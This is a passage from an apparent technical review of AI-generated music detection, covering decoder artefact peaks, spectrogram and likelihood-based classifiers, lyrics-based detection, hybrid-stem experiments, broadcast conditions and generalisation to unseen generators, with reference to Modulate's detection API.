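The signals inside a real decoder vary, but they usually have a large constant part as well. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out where the extra tones appear. Inserting zeros copies the signal's whole spectrum, its breakdown into frequencies, at regular intervals. The constant part makes a peak at 0 Hz, and each copy of the spectrum includes a copy of that peak. This gives a simple formula:

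**peak frequencies = n × f, for n = 0, 1, 2, … up to k ÷ 2, rounded down**

Here *k* is the stride and *f* is the number of values per second going into the layer. A layer with a stride of 8 produces five peaks, counting the one at 0 Hz.

The blending step could in principle remove the peaks. In the example above, a kernel of four equal weights would turn the pulses back into a flat line. But a kernel often has only three, five or seven weights, and training is unlikely to produce one of the few combinations that cancel every peak. Designers can also weaken the peaks by filling the gaps by interpolation instead of with zeros, but this is less common because it can make high frequencies less accurate.

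Most decoders stack several of these layers, and each one copies the peaks left by the layers before it. The total number of peaks is half the product of the strides, rounded down, plus one. Encodec, an open-source neural codec (a network that compresses and rebuilds audio), has strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2. Their product is 320, so the 48 kHz version of its decoder starts with 48,000 ÷ 320 = 150 values per second.

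| Stage | Stride | Values per second | Highest possible frequency | Peaks |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Input | – | 150 | 75 Hz | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 8 | 1,200 | 600 Hz | 5 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 6,000 | 3,000 Hz | 21 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 24,000 | 12,000 Hz | 81 |
| Layer 4 | 2 | 48,000 | 24,000 Hz | 161 |

The finished audio can have a peak every 150 Hz, from 0 to 24,000 Hz. The calculation of these frequencies uses only the strides and the sampling rate, so the peaks should be in the same places for a piano ballad and a metal song.

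Afchar and colleagues tested this by training another codec, DAC, four times on three music collections, using one collection twice with different random starting points. The peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four versions, with slightly different heights. The experiment matters because the mathematics covers only simple chains of layers, and real decoders have other components that might have moved or erased the peaks.

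### How a detector finds the peaks

The peaks are small next to the music, so Afchar and colleagues extract them in three steps:

1. Average the log spectrum over the whole track. Notes come and go, but the artefacts stay at the same frequencies, so the melody blurs into a smooth slope and the peaks remain.
2. Subtract the local floor, which is the lowest level within a sliding range of frequencies.
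3. Keep whatever rises above the floor, usually between 5 and 16 kHz. Melodies have less energy there, and MP3 compression often removes the frequencies above it.

A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, then learns which peaks indicate a generator. It was tested on human songs and on copies of those songs rebuilt by three codecs, and it classified at least 99.6% of each group correctly. Since the copies contained the same music as the originals, the classifier couldn't have relied on differences in style or composition.

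The method also works on commercial generators. It flagged every test track from Suno v3.5 and from one version of Udio, and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human tracks. Suno and Udio keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't check whether the peaks match the strides. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues later retrained the method on Suno v5 and measured 99.9% precision on unaltered audio (*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, 2026).

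Artefact detectors can work on short windows like the ones in Modulate's API, without averaging over a whole track. In *Detection of AI-Generated Stems within Hybrid Human-AI Music*, Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) retrained a detector on short excerpts, again using songs rebuilt by Encodec. With five seconds of audio, it caught 99.7% of the rebuilt excerpts and wrongly flagged 0.08% of the originals, compared with 99.1% and 0.5% with two seconds. Four seconds is probably long enough, at least for unaltered audio from a decoder the detector was trained on.

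The peaks show that a neural decoder produced the waveform, not that an AI composed or performed the music. Humans composed and played the songs that were rebuilt in these tests. A musician who runs a real recording through a neural tool could leave similar traces in it. Rigaud and colleagues point out that a popular program for splitting songs into stems also contains transposed convolutions, although its traces didn't seem to affect their results.

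The method can also miss generated music. A generator with a different decoder may leave different peaks, or none, so the classifier needs training examples from each design. In a hybrid track, human stems can mask the peaks in the AI stems. Anyone can also move the peaks by changing the playback speed. Speeding a track up by 10% moves a peak from 6,000 Hz to 6,600 Hz, where the classifier may not detect it.

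Dugelay and colleagues designed their detector to handle changes in speed. A speed change multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so on a logarithmic scale the whole pattern shifts without changing shape. The detector looks for the pattern at every possible shift, and the best match also shows how much the speed changed.

### Classifiers that learn their own cues

A more common approach is to train a neural network on many labeled human and AI tracks so that it learns the differences. The network usually receives a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. It can use decoder peaks as well as other cues, such as odd consonants or unnatural cymbal decay.

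Generators also make musical mistakes that a classifier might learn to recognize. Liu and colleagues found piano passages with more than ten notes at once, guitar phrases beyond the range of the fretboard, and wind parts that leave the player no time to breathe. They give examples but don't report how often these mistakes occur. Such mistakes would be risky as evidence on their own, because a human producer who programs a piano part on a computer can also write eleven-note chords.

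Spectrogram classifiers do extremely well on music like their training data. In Liu and colleagues' main test, five of them averaged between 99.5% and 99.8% across human and AI tracks, compared with 97.6% for the artefact method. But the order changed when the researchers tried 8,672 human tracks from a different source, all uploaded before 2010:

| Detector | Human tracks correctly passed |
| - | - |
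| Artefact method | 94.4% |
| Best spectrogram classifier | 79.8% |
| Each of the other four spectrogram classifiers | under 60% |

Four classifiers with near-perfect scores in the main test wrongly flagged more than 40% of these recordings. There is a clear reason for the artefact method to do better, since real recordings should not contain a decoder's peaks. But Liu and colleagues caution that it also missed many tracks from some unfamiliar generators, so part of its advantage may come from a general tendency to label tracks as human.

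The classifiers may have learned differences between their training files that have little to do with AI. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) cites earlier findings that the sampling rate, the bitrate or the silence at the start of a file can be enough to separate human from AI tracks in existing datasets. A classifier that relies on such a difference will score very well on files like those it was trained on, but worse on human music in a different format.

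A detector can also build on a network that has already learned about music from a large collection of recordings. Du and colleagues use one called MuQ, which they leave unchanged. They summarize five seconds of audio as 2,048 numbers and train a small linear classifier on these numbers for each generator. A fixed rule chose which of MuQ's 13 layers to take the numbers from, and it always picked one of the first two. Early layers tend to stay close to the sound itself, so the useful evidence may be more in the texture of the audio than in the harmony or song structure.

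A separate classifier for each generator is easy to add, but each one adds false positives. If twelve classifiers each wrongly flagged 5% of human tracks, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). To keep the total at 5%, Du and colleagues limit each classifier's false-positive rate to about 0.43%. Even with this limit, 25 tracks from a new generator were enough for the system to detect 93% of its music on average.

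### Models trained only on human music

A detector can also learn what human music sounds like and flag whatever seems unlikely. This is appealing because it needs no examples from any generator. Han, Wang and Gui (2026), in *MusicDET*, built a detector of this kind using a normalizing flow, a network that computes a reversible function. The function turns features of a four-second clip into a point in a space where human music should follow a simple bell curve. The model then calculates how likely the clip is:

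**log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|**

Here *x* is the clip's features and *f* is the function. The first term is higher when the transformed clip is near the center of the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around the clip. Training adjusts the function to make human recordings as likely as possible, and at test time a low value counts as evidence that the clip is AI-generated.

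MusicDET was trained without any AI music, yet its equal error rate averaged 4.5% across five open-source generators. The best conventional detector averaged 11.5%. That comparison favors MusicDET, because each conventional detector was trained on music from only one generator and tested on all five. On a second dataset, of Suno and Udio songs, MusicDET's error rate was 2.9%, compared with 1.2% for the best conventional detector.

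Such a model might flag human music merely because it is unusual. Han and colleagues tested for this by removing all the jazz from the training data, and the error rate on jazz was 2.5%. When they removed piano music instead, the error rate on piano was 4.1%. These results are encouraging, but jazz shares its instruments and recording methods with a lot of other music, so they may not carry over to less familiar traditions.

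Some kinds of processing caused much more trouble. Shifting the pitch by up to two semitones raised the error rate to 44.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Re-encoding as a low-quality MP3 raised it to 41.8%. Equalization and reverberation made little difference.

Another objection, a theoretical one, is that a model of normal data can rate strange data as more likely than normal data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained normalizing flows on photos of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and the models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photos. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) links the effect to the tendency of simpler images to get higher likelihoods.

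A detector that flags only unlikely sequences could mistake a generated track for a human one, because a track that is smoother and more predictable than real recordings could get a high likelihood. Suppose, for comparison, that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Its most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. The detector would therefore accept 100 heads as normal, even though this result would almost never come up, because far more sequences mix heads and tails.

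More training data wouldn't necessarily help. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites work showing that the problem can arise even when the model has learned the probabilities perfectly. One proposed remedy is to check whether a clip's likelihood is typical of human music, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as evidence that the clip was generated.

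*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that ranking by likelihood is the best possible method if the abnormal examples are spread evenly over the space of possible inputs. Generated music isn't spread evenly, because generators are trained to produce music in the same region of that space as human recordings. The paper also cites a theorem that no detector trained only on normal data can learn to catch every kind of abnormal data.

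Du and colleagues raise the likelihood objection against MusicDET, but they don't show it failing in this way. MusicDET's low error rates suggest that the problem wasn't severe for the generators in its tests, though it might be for better ones. They also object that a model trained only on human music can't use AI examples when they are available. This objection seems stronger, and Han and colleagues' own results support it, since a version that also trained on AI music cut the average error rate on the open-source generators from 4.5% to 0.9%.

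### Detection from the lyrics

Detectors can also use the lyrics. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) uses speech recognition to transcribe the singing, then a language model to turn the transcript into numbers that represent its content and style. A separate speech model captures how the singer delivers the words, including rhythm and intonation. A small classifier combines the outputs of both models.

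The lyrics detector scored an average of 94.9% across human songs and Suno songs with AI-written lyrics, in nine languages. This was slightly below the 97.4% of a spectrogram classifier. But changing the pitch of the AI songs cut the spectrogram classifier's score to 59%, while the lyrics detector's stayed at 93.9%. Pitch changes destroy much of the fine detail in the sound but leave the words intact.

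The main limitation is that lyrics are only indirect evidence of how a recording was made. When Suno generated songs from human-written lyrics, the speech features separated them from real songs no better than chance, and the transcripts scored only 65% to 68%. The method can't analyze instrumentals. It could also flag a real singer performing AI-written words, which would be a false positive for a distributor that cares about the recording but useful for a publisher that cares about the lyrics, since ordinary audio detectors can't catch this case.

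### Where Modulate's approach fits

Pappas describes Modulate's detector as a model of authentic audio that flags whatever falls outside it, an approach similar to MusicDET's. He contrasts this with "brittle" models that rely on the known errors of particular generators.

There is a good case for basing detection on human music, because it changes more slowly than generators do. Generator companies can redesign a decoder whenever they like, and a detector built around the old peaks may then miss the new model's songs until someone collects examples and retrains it. MusicDET shows that learning from human music alone can be enough for a detector to catch songs from generators that were not in its training data.

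Detectors that use known errors can fail suddenly on a new generator, but repairing them can take little time or data. Dugelay and colleagues' detector trains in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and Du and colleagues' needs only 25 tracks. In Liu and colleagues' test, the artefact method was also the least likely to label unfamiliar human musicians' work as AI-generated, which is the mistake Modulate most emphasizes avoiding.

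Pappas partly credits the principle for the model's claimed resistance to autotune and heavy compression. MusicDET gives some reason for doubt, because it learned from human music alone and still failed badly after simple pitch shifts. A model trained on many processed human recordings might do better, and Pappas's reference to audio "under different conditions" may mean that Modulate used such recordings. But Modulate still warns about heavily processed tracks, so the problem remains.

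Modulate's software may not follow the principle closely. People outside the company don't know what kind of models it uses, so they can't say whether the models calculate likelihoods. If the models don't, the likelihood objection may not apply.

The "broader AI generation patterns" in Modulate's launch release would be hard to learn without training on AI music. If Modulate did train on it, the detector is probably closer to an ordinary classifier, or to the version of MusicDET trained on both human and AI music, than to a model trained only on human music. That might well make it more accurate, but it would also give Modulate more reason to keep collecting songs from new generators such as Suno v6.

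## Experiments on songs that mix human and AI parts

Modulate's main selling point is that its API scores vocals and instrumentals separately. On its product page, Modulate says that most detectors "break down on hybrid tracks", and Pappas writes that Modulate's own model isn't confused by them. Researchers at Deezer and at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona tested detectors on hybrid tracks in 2026, though not Modulate's. Their results support Modulate's claim about most detectors, but give some reason to doubt Pappas's claim about Modulate's model.

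### How an ordinary detector handles a hybrid track

Rigaud and colleagues at Deezer started with separate vocal and accompaniment stems for 150 songs. They made an "AI" copy of each stem by running it through the neural codec Encodec, whose decoder leaves artefacts similar to a generator's. They then mixed the stems in four ways: all human, all AI, AI vocals over human backing, and human vocals over AI backing. They also varied the volume of one stem in five steps, from 12 decibels below its original level to 12 above (about a quarter to four times its original amplitude), which produced 3,000 mixes.

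They first tried an artefact detector that gives one answer for a whole track. It made no mistakes on songs that were all human or all AI. On the hybrids, the share it flagged depended heavily on which stem was AI:

| Change in the AI stem's volume | AI vocals over human backing | Human vocals over AI backing |
| - | - | - |
| −12 dB | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| −6 dB | 31.3% | 98.7% |
| None | 55.3% | 98.7% |
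| +6 dB | 78.7% | 99.3% |
| +12 dB | 88.7% | 100.0% |

At the original volume, the detector missed almost half of the songs with an AI singer and a real band. It caught nearly all the songs with a real singer and AI backing, even when the backing was very quiet. But it gave those songs the same label as fully generated ones, so the label would not have shown that the singer was real.

Rigaud and colleagues think the difference comes from percussion. The detector looks for artefacts between 5 and 16 kHz, where cymbals and other drums are usually louder than a voice. Singers also pause between phrases, so artefacts in the vocals contribute less to the track's average.

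Modulate reports the opposite pattern. Its API has a known gap in detecting AI backing, but Ennis writes that it reliably detects AI vocals over human music. This may be because Modulate's vocal model relies on other cues, perhaps ones carried over from its work on speech. Buyers can't assume that the error rates in the table apply to Modulate.

### Why separating the stems first doesn't solve the problem

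Splitting songs into stems and running the detector on each stem produced many false positives when Rigaud and colleagues tried it with Demucs, a popular separation program. With both stems at their original volume, the detector wrongly flagged the real vocals as AI in 94.7% of songs with AI backing, and the real backing in 38% of songs with AI vocals.

The likely reason is that artefacts leak between stems. Demucs was trained to separate voices from instruments, and nothing in that training required it to assign faint decoder artefacts to the correct stem. When it extracts a real voice from a mix with AI backing, some of the backing's artefacts end up in the vocal stem, where the detector finds them. The leak is probably worse from backing to vocals than the reverse because the backing has stronger artefacts at the frequencies the detector uses.

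Rigaud and colleagues saw signs of this leak in a song with AI vocals over a real band. They scored the mix, the separated vocals and the separated backing every few moments, and all three scores rose and fell together. With a clean separation, the score for the backing would have stayed near zero. The scores for both separated stems fell to zero after the AI singer stopped at 177 seconds. Demucs was still processing the band then, so its artefacts don't seem to explain the result.

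The same approach also works badly for speech. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MixedTruth*, added a separation step to ten synthetic-speech detectors and tested them on voices over background sound. Equal error rates rose for seven of the ten, including the five that had done best without separation. For one of those five, the rate rose from 16.8% to 31.6%.

These results don't prove that separation is useless, because neither team retrained its detectors on separated audio, which sounds different from their training recordings. Rigaud and colleagues also cite SingFake, an earlier study of AI singing, in which separating the voice first helped some detectors but not others. If Modulate's software separates the voice first, the company could have trained its vocal model on separated voices, so the 94.7% can't be assumed to apply to Modulate.

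It does show that a buyer should first test whether the API mislabels a real singer over AI backing as `ai-vocal-music`. A distributor that only wanted to know whether the song contained any AI might not mind this mistake, but the singer would have good reason to object.

Scoring each four-second window separately doesn't prevent this mistake. Modulate advertises "window-level visibility into mixed tracks", which helps when a song switches between human and AI sections. But in most hybrid tracks, the vocals and instruments play at the same time, so each window contains both.

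### A better method and its remaining errors

Rigaud and colleagues got much better results by running the detector on the original mix and using Demucs only to estimate how loud each stem was. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the song into overlapping two-second chunks and give each chunk of the full mix an AI score.
2. Separate the stems and calculate the relative energy of the vocals and backing in 16 frequency bands.
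3. Give the AI score and the 16 energy ratios to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the vocals are AI. A second network does the same for the backing.
4. Average each network's estimates over the song, and flag the stem if the average is above 0.5.

The loudness of each stem shows which one the mix's score mostly reflects. If the singer is much louder than the band and the mix scores close to zero, the singer is probably human. If the band is much louder and the mix scores close to one, the band is probably AI, but the score reveals little about the singer, so the estimate for the vocals stays near 0.5. Over a whole song, the chunks in which the singer is much louder can show whether the vocals are human or AI.

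In this two-stem experiment, a middling score suggests that exactly one stem is AI, since two human stems would score near zero and two AI stems near one. If the band is much louder than the singer, the AI stem is probably the vocals, because a loud AI band would have produced a higher score.

This method reduced the share of real singers wrongly flagged as AI over AI backing from 94.7% to 26.2%. Songs are hardest to label when one stem stays quiet and the mix gets an extreme score throughout, because they then provide almost no evidence about the quiet stem. This happens to vocals more often than to backing.

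The true error rate may be higher, because Demucs's developers had trained it on the same collection of songs, so it probably separated them better than it would separate unfamiliar music. When Rigaud and colleagues gave the networks the true energy of each stem instead of an estimate, the networks wrongly labeled human vocals as AI-generated less often, so better separation should help. The researchers describe the performance as "still modest" and recommend letting artists contest decisions, especially where money is at stake.

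Zheng and colleagues also got better results when their detector kept the original mix and used the separated voice and background as extra evidence. Adding the separated sounds to a standard speech model reduced its equal error rate for synthetic backgrounds from 38.6% to 7.4%.

### Measuring how much of a mix is AI

A detector could also estimate how much of a song is AI instead of choosing between two labels. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, define this amount as the share of the sound's energy that comes from AI stems:

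**AI energy ratio = (sum of r² over the AI stems) ÷ (sum of r² over all stems)**

Here *r* is a stem's root-mean-square amplitude, a measure of its average strength. Suppose a song's vocals have an *r* of 0.2, its drums 0.3, its bass 0.2 and its guitar 0.1. The squares are 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.18. If only the drums are AI, the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. If only the guitar is AI, it is 0.01 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.06. In both cases one stem out of four is AI, but the drums have nine times the guitar's energy.

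This ratio isn't comparable to Modulate's AI scores, which weight windows by length and not by loudness.

Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues took 240 professionally produced songs, made an Encodec copy of every stem, and mixed the human and AI stems in every combination. A song with *n* stems has 2ⁿ combinations, and the 240 songs produced 21,212 mixes in total.

They first tested a conventional detector that was more than 99% accurate on songs that were all human or all AI. Its score rose with the AI energy ratio, but unevenly. The median score stayed around 0.05 for mixes with a ratio below 0.5 and reached about 0.97 only above 0.9. When AI stems supplied 40% to 50% of the energy, the median was 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have labeled most of those songs human.

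The researchers then trained a network of the same design to estimate the ratio directly. On 1,792 mixes of 24 songs not used in training, its estimates were off by 0.076 on average. The conventional detector's scores, treated as estimates of the ratio, were off by 0.289, worse than guessing the average ratio every time.

The new estimator was less useful for finding small amounts of AI. It gave fully human songs a ratio of roughly 0.05 to 0.10, so it couldn't reliably tell them apart from the song with an AI guitar in the example above. It might suit a service that only needs to know whether a song is mostly AI, but a service that bans any AI use would need something more sensitive.

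### Why drums are easier to detect than bass

The detector's success also depended on the instrument. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues looked at songs with exactly four stems: vocals, drums, bass and guitar. The conventional detector's scores clearly distinguished AI drums and guitar from human ones, but overlapped a lot for vocals and bass.

The reason seems to be the frequencies each instrument produces. AI drums and guitar differed clearly from the originals above about 2,500 Hz. AI vocals differed only slightly, and AI bass hardly at all, at least in the range up to 5,000 Hz that the researchers examined. Training on the energy ratio made AI vocals and bass somewhat easier to detect, so they did contain a little evidence that a detector could learn to use.

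In September, Deezer researchers extended the work on separate stems to more instruments. *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026) describes a single network that can classify any stem. The network compares two maps of a song, each divided into cells by time and by 32 frequency bands. One map shows how likely each cell of the mix is to contain AI sound, and the other shows how much of the cell's energy comes from the stem being tested. If the signs of AI appear mainly where the guitar is loud, the guitar is probably AI.

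The network worked well on vocals, drums and guitar, even though its training never included guitar as a separate stem. It wrongly flagged human piano more often, partly because Demucs separates piano badly. It did no better than chance on separated bass, and the researchers dropped bass from the stems it judges. Demucs removes many of the bass's higher harmonics, leaving mostly low frequencies, where the map of AI sound is least reliable. Namballa and colleagues conclude that separation quality is the main obstacle.

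When a stem was silent, the network's estimate stayed near 0.5, which a customer could mistake for weak evidence of AI. Modulate's API avoids this by returning `null` for silent stems.

Modulate gives two scores rather than one for each instrument, so if a producer adds AI drums to a human band, the instrumental score has to cover both. Namballa and colleagues left out one test because a stem that mixed human and AI instruments had no single correct label. Modulate doesn't explain what its instrumental score means for a mixed band. Going by these experiments, a detector might flag AI drums but miss an AI bass line, so a low instrumental score doesn't prove that every player was human.

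### How much difference four-second windows make

Short windows show more precisely where a song contains AI, but they give the detector less evidence. The test of short excerpts by Rigaud and colleagues, on audio that was fully human or fully AI, covered four lengths:

| Chunk length | AI chunks detected | Human chunks wrongly flagged |
| - | - | - |
| 10 seconds | 99.73% | 0.03% |
| 5 seconds | 99.69% | 0.08% |
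| 2 seconds | 99.14% | 0.52% |
| 1 second | 96.86% | 2.02% |

Going from five seconds to one made the false-positive rate 25 times as high. If Modulate's detector behaved like this one, its false-positive rate on four-second windows would be between 0.08% and 0.52%.

Those rates are low for one window, but a three-minute song has 45 windows. If mistakes were independent, between 4% and 21% of human songs would have at least one wrongly flagged window. Mistakes probably cluster in certain songs, so the real share would be lower, but flagging a song because of a single window is still risky. This is a problem for Ennis's suggestion that customers could flag an AI chorus and ignore the verses. To reduce the risk, they could require several neighbouring windows to be flagged.

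Longer windows also helped in other experiments. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues' estimator had an average error of 0.104 with one-second windows and 0.076 with five-second ones. Liu and colleagues found that detectors did better with 30-second excerpts than with 10-second ones. Four seconds seems a reasonable compromise for locating AI content, and these results support Modulate's advice to judge a song by its clip-level verdict.

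### How far codec copies can stand in for real AI music

All three studies of hybrid music used Encodec copies of human recordings instead of real AI stems, because no public collection of hybrid tracks from commercial generators existed and codec copies rule out differences in style.

But a copy of a human singer is still a human performance. Real AI vocals might be easier to detect than these copies if they have strange pronunciation or phrasing, or harder if the generator's decoder leaves weaker artefacts. The researchers also added the stems together without the adjustment, compression and mastering that a producer would usually apply. The percentages may therefore be quite different for commercial songs. The leakage between stems seems more likely to occur in those songs too, because it comes from the separation program, but nobody has tested this with Suno or Udio stems.

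Liu and colleagues used a real generator to make a different kind of hybrid. They asked 31 professional musicians how they would change human-made pieces, turned the suggestions into prompts, and used a version of the generator MusicGen to remix the pieces. Humans made the original music, but the generator produced all the sound in the final versions.

Two commercial detectors, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, misclassified 39.6% and 21.0% of these remixes as human. Ircam Amplify also missed 28.9% of ordinary AI music, so the human source material may explain only part of its result. Resemble AI's lower miss rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because it also flagged 70.8% of human tracks. The best research classifier missed none of the remixes, so human source material doesn't necessarily hide the generator's traces.

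A record label could run a more relevant test of Modulate's API by taking a vocal stem from a singer it knows, mixing it once with the original band and once with backing from Suno, and comparing the two vocal scores. If the singer's score rises sharply with the AI backing, the API has the leakage problem. The label could repeat the test with an AI singer over a human band, and at several volumes. When an artist supplies the stems of a finished song, the label could also submit each one alone, which avoids having to separate them from the mix.

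### Music under speech

AI-generated music is also hard to detect on television and radio, where music is often short and played under speech. López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*. They used Suno v3.5 to continue human-made production music, then mixed the human and AI versions with speech from television. Their collection has 3,294 one-minute excerpts whose timing and volume follow real broadcasts.

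The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100% for a perfect detector. On clean music, one detector scored 99.97% and three others scored nearly 93%. Adding almost inaudible speech lowered each detector's score by about 10%. On the full broadcast excerpts, the best detector scored 61.1%, and the one that had scored 99.97% on clean music scored 27.6%.

Speech hurt that detector's performance more than short excerpts did. It lost less than 10% with one second of clean music, but fell to 66% with a fifth of a second. Two of the other detectors already dropped to 72% with two seconds, probably because they rely more on how the music develops over time.

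Detection was even harder on real television. In *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) collected 40 hours of recordings, about half with AI music and half with human music. To be confident in the AI labels, they included only AI tracks that five detectors had all flagged in clean form. One of those detectors scored an F1 of 18.6% on the broadcasts. A version trained on music mixed with speech reached 47.2%.

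Most of the errors were missed AI music, while human music usually got scores near zero. The recordings came from a low-quality monitoring archive, which made detection harder than it would be with a normal broadcast signal. But both detectors also did worse when the music was in the background, so poor sound quality doesn't explain all the errors.

Modulate's initial check for speech and music may help its software choose which parts of a broadcast to score, but speech still masks some of the evidence in the music. If its detector has similar trouble, a broadcaster or rights organisation could trust a `not-ai-music` verdict much less for music under a presenter's voice than for the same track played alone.

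## Experiments on new generators and on processed recordings

Modulate also claims that its detector recognizes AI music even when the music comes from a generator its developers didn't study or has been through ordinary studio processing. The company hasn't published an experiment on either claim. Researchers have run such experiments on other detectors, most of which performed poorly on new generators, processed audio or both.

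### Music from generators a detector hasn't seen

A detector can miss songs from a new version of a generator even if it was trained on an older version. Dugelay and colleagues tested SpecTTTra, a widely used open-source spectrogram classifier, on songs from Suno v3.5 and v5. Its developers had trained it on a collection that included songs from v3.5 but not v5. The published scores imply that it caught nearly all the v3.5 songs but only about 23% of the v5 songs. The v3.5 result may overstate its accuracy, because those test songs came from the same collection as the training songs.

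*Melody or Machine* (Batra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attributes detectors' failures on new generators to training collections that draw on only a few generators. Classifiers trained on these collections tend to learn superficial patterns specific to those generators, and music from a new generator may lack those patterns.

Du and colleagues tested how well detectors catch music from new generators, using twelve that were first released between 2023 and 2025. They introduced the generators one at a time and, before training a detector on each one, measured how much of that generator's music the detector already caught. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of human tracks. Their own detector, IncrementDET, caught 57.2% on average. SpecTTTra caught at most 27.4%, even when they retrained it from scratch on every earlier generator.

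IncrementDET probably did better on unfamiliar music because it uses features from MuQ, a pretrained music network, rather than because it has a separate small classifier for each generator. A single classifier using the same features caught 59.7%.

The averages also hide huge differences between generators. In another experiment, the researchers trained both detectors on eleven generators and tested them on the twelfth. These are some of the results, again at a 5% false-positive rate:

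| Generator left out of training | Caught by IncrementDET | Caught by SpecTTTra |
| - | - | - |
| Mustango | 100.0% | 42.0% |
| MusicGen | 99.0% | 58.0% |
| LeVo | 94.5% | 63.5% |
| InspireMusic | 80.5% | 13.0% |
| Suno | 25.5% | 34.5% |
| DiffRhythm 1 | 14.5% | 4.5% |
| Mureka | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| DiffRhythm 2 | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Flagging tracks at random would catch 5%, so the results for the last few generators are close to useless. Suno and Mureka are the two commercial services in the test, and distributors are particularly likely to receive tracks made with Suno. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is closer to what a large distributor could tolerate, IncrementDET caught 9.5% of the Suno tracks and none of the Mureka tracks.

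IncrementDET did best when its training included a generator of similar design. This was true for seven of the twelve generators, and for five of those seven, the similar generator's classifier gave the highest score on most of the tracks that IncrementDET detected. So a vendor could truthfully say that its detector works on generators it wasn't trained on, but the detector could still fail on one with a new design.

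These results may not carry over well to Modulate. All the tracks were instrumental, whereas Modulate has a separate model for vocals, which might transfer better. The researchers also removed all frequencies above 8 kHz, which contain much of the evidence that artefact detectors use.

### Catching up with a new generator

Detectors can recover quickly once they have examples from a new generator. With 25 tracks from the missing generator, IncrementDET's average rose from 68.0% to 93.2%. It scored at least 97.5% on ten of the twelve generators, but only 57.0% on Suno. With 700 tracks, the average was 98.8%.

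Du and colleagues also trained SpecTTTra further on 25 tracks from the new generator. It then detected 84.6% of that generator's music, but its average on the other eleven fell from 94.8% to 43.1%. IncrementDET avoids this drop because adding a classifier leaves the old ones unchanged, and it still detected 99.2% of music from the other eleven. Adding a classifier took 9 to 14 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 14 to 26 minutes to retrain SpecTTTra on all the data.

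The cost is extra false positives. The limit of about 0.43% on each of twelve classifiers comes from the Šidák correction, a standard formula for combining many tests:

**rate allowed per classifier = 1 − (1 − target)^(1/n)**

Here *n* is the number of classifiers, and the formula assumes that their mistakes are independent. But the classifiers often flagged the same human tracks, so the total without the correction rose to only 33.6% after twelve generators, rather than the 46% that independent mistakes would produce. With the correction, the total stayed at or below 4.3% on human music from familiar sources but reached 7.9% on music from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training.

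The correction also makes thresholds very strict. With twelve classifiers, the roughly nine highest-scoring human tracks out of 2,000 determine each threshold, so a few AI tracks mislabeled as human can raise it enough that the classifier misses many AI tracks. During an early check, the researchers found that some of their "human" tracks were probably AI-generated. Removing 32 of them raised the share of Suno tracks detected from 47.3% to 84.9%.

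Anyone who tests Modulate's API on recent uploads could have the same problem. If some of the songs labeled human came from Suno, the tester would count correct flags as false positives and might raise the threshold to avoid them.

How quickly a vendor updates its detector may matter as much to a buyer as how well the detector generalizes. IncrementDET detected 11.5% of tracks from the generator Mureka before being trained on its songs, while ACRCloud reports 99.76% accuracy on Mureka. The two tests differ in many ways, but ACRCloud presumably had Mureka songs to train on.

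### Detectors that treat anything unfamiliar as AI

MUSEBENCH, the public test by Liu and colleagues, contains 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators. Liu and colleagues used it to test nine research detectors and two commercial APIs. They retrained each research detector ten times, leaving out a different generator each time.

One of them, a spectrogram classifier called ResNet18, missed at most 0.9% of the tracks from any generator absent from its training, but it wrongly flagged 71.6% of the tracks in the separate test on human music uploaded before 2010. Its low miss rate therefore does not by itself show that Modulate's claim is achievable.

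| Detector | Worst miss rate on an unseen generator | Pre-2010 human tracks wrongly flagged |
| - | - | - |
| ResNet18 | 0.9% | 71.6% |
| AST | 7.4% | 20.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 40.1% | 56.5% |
| ViT | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| SpecTTTra | 51.8% | 60.3% |
| Artefact method | 97.3% | 5.6% |

ResNet18 may label most unfamiliar audio as AI, whether it comes from a new generator or an old record. The artefact method, by contrast, missed almost all the music from some new generators. AST did better than three of the other detectors in both columns, so a detector can improve on one without getting worse on the other. A high detection rate on new generators is weak evidence that a detector works unless its false-positive rate on unfamiliar human music is also known.

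When trained without Suno songs, SpecTTTra missed 0.8% of them in Liu and colleagues' test but 65.5% in Du and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues used songs with vocals from Suno v3.5 and earlier. They took both their Suno and Udio songs from one earlier collection, so even with Suno left out, the detector could still have learned something from the Udio songs about how that collection stored its files.

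Du and colleagues used instrumentals from newer Suno versions and converted all their audio to the same sampling rate, loudness and length. Their result seems the better guide to what happens when Suno releases a new model.

### Two commercial APIs on ten generators

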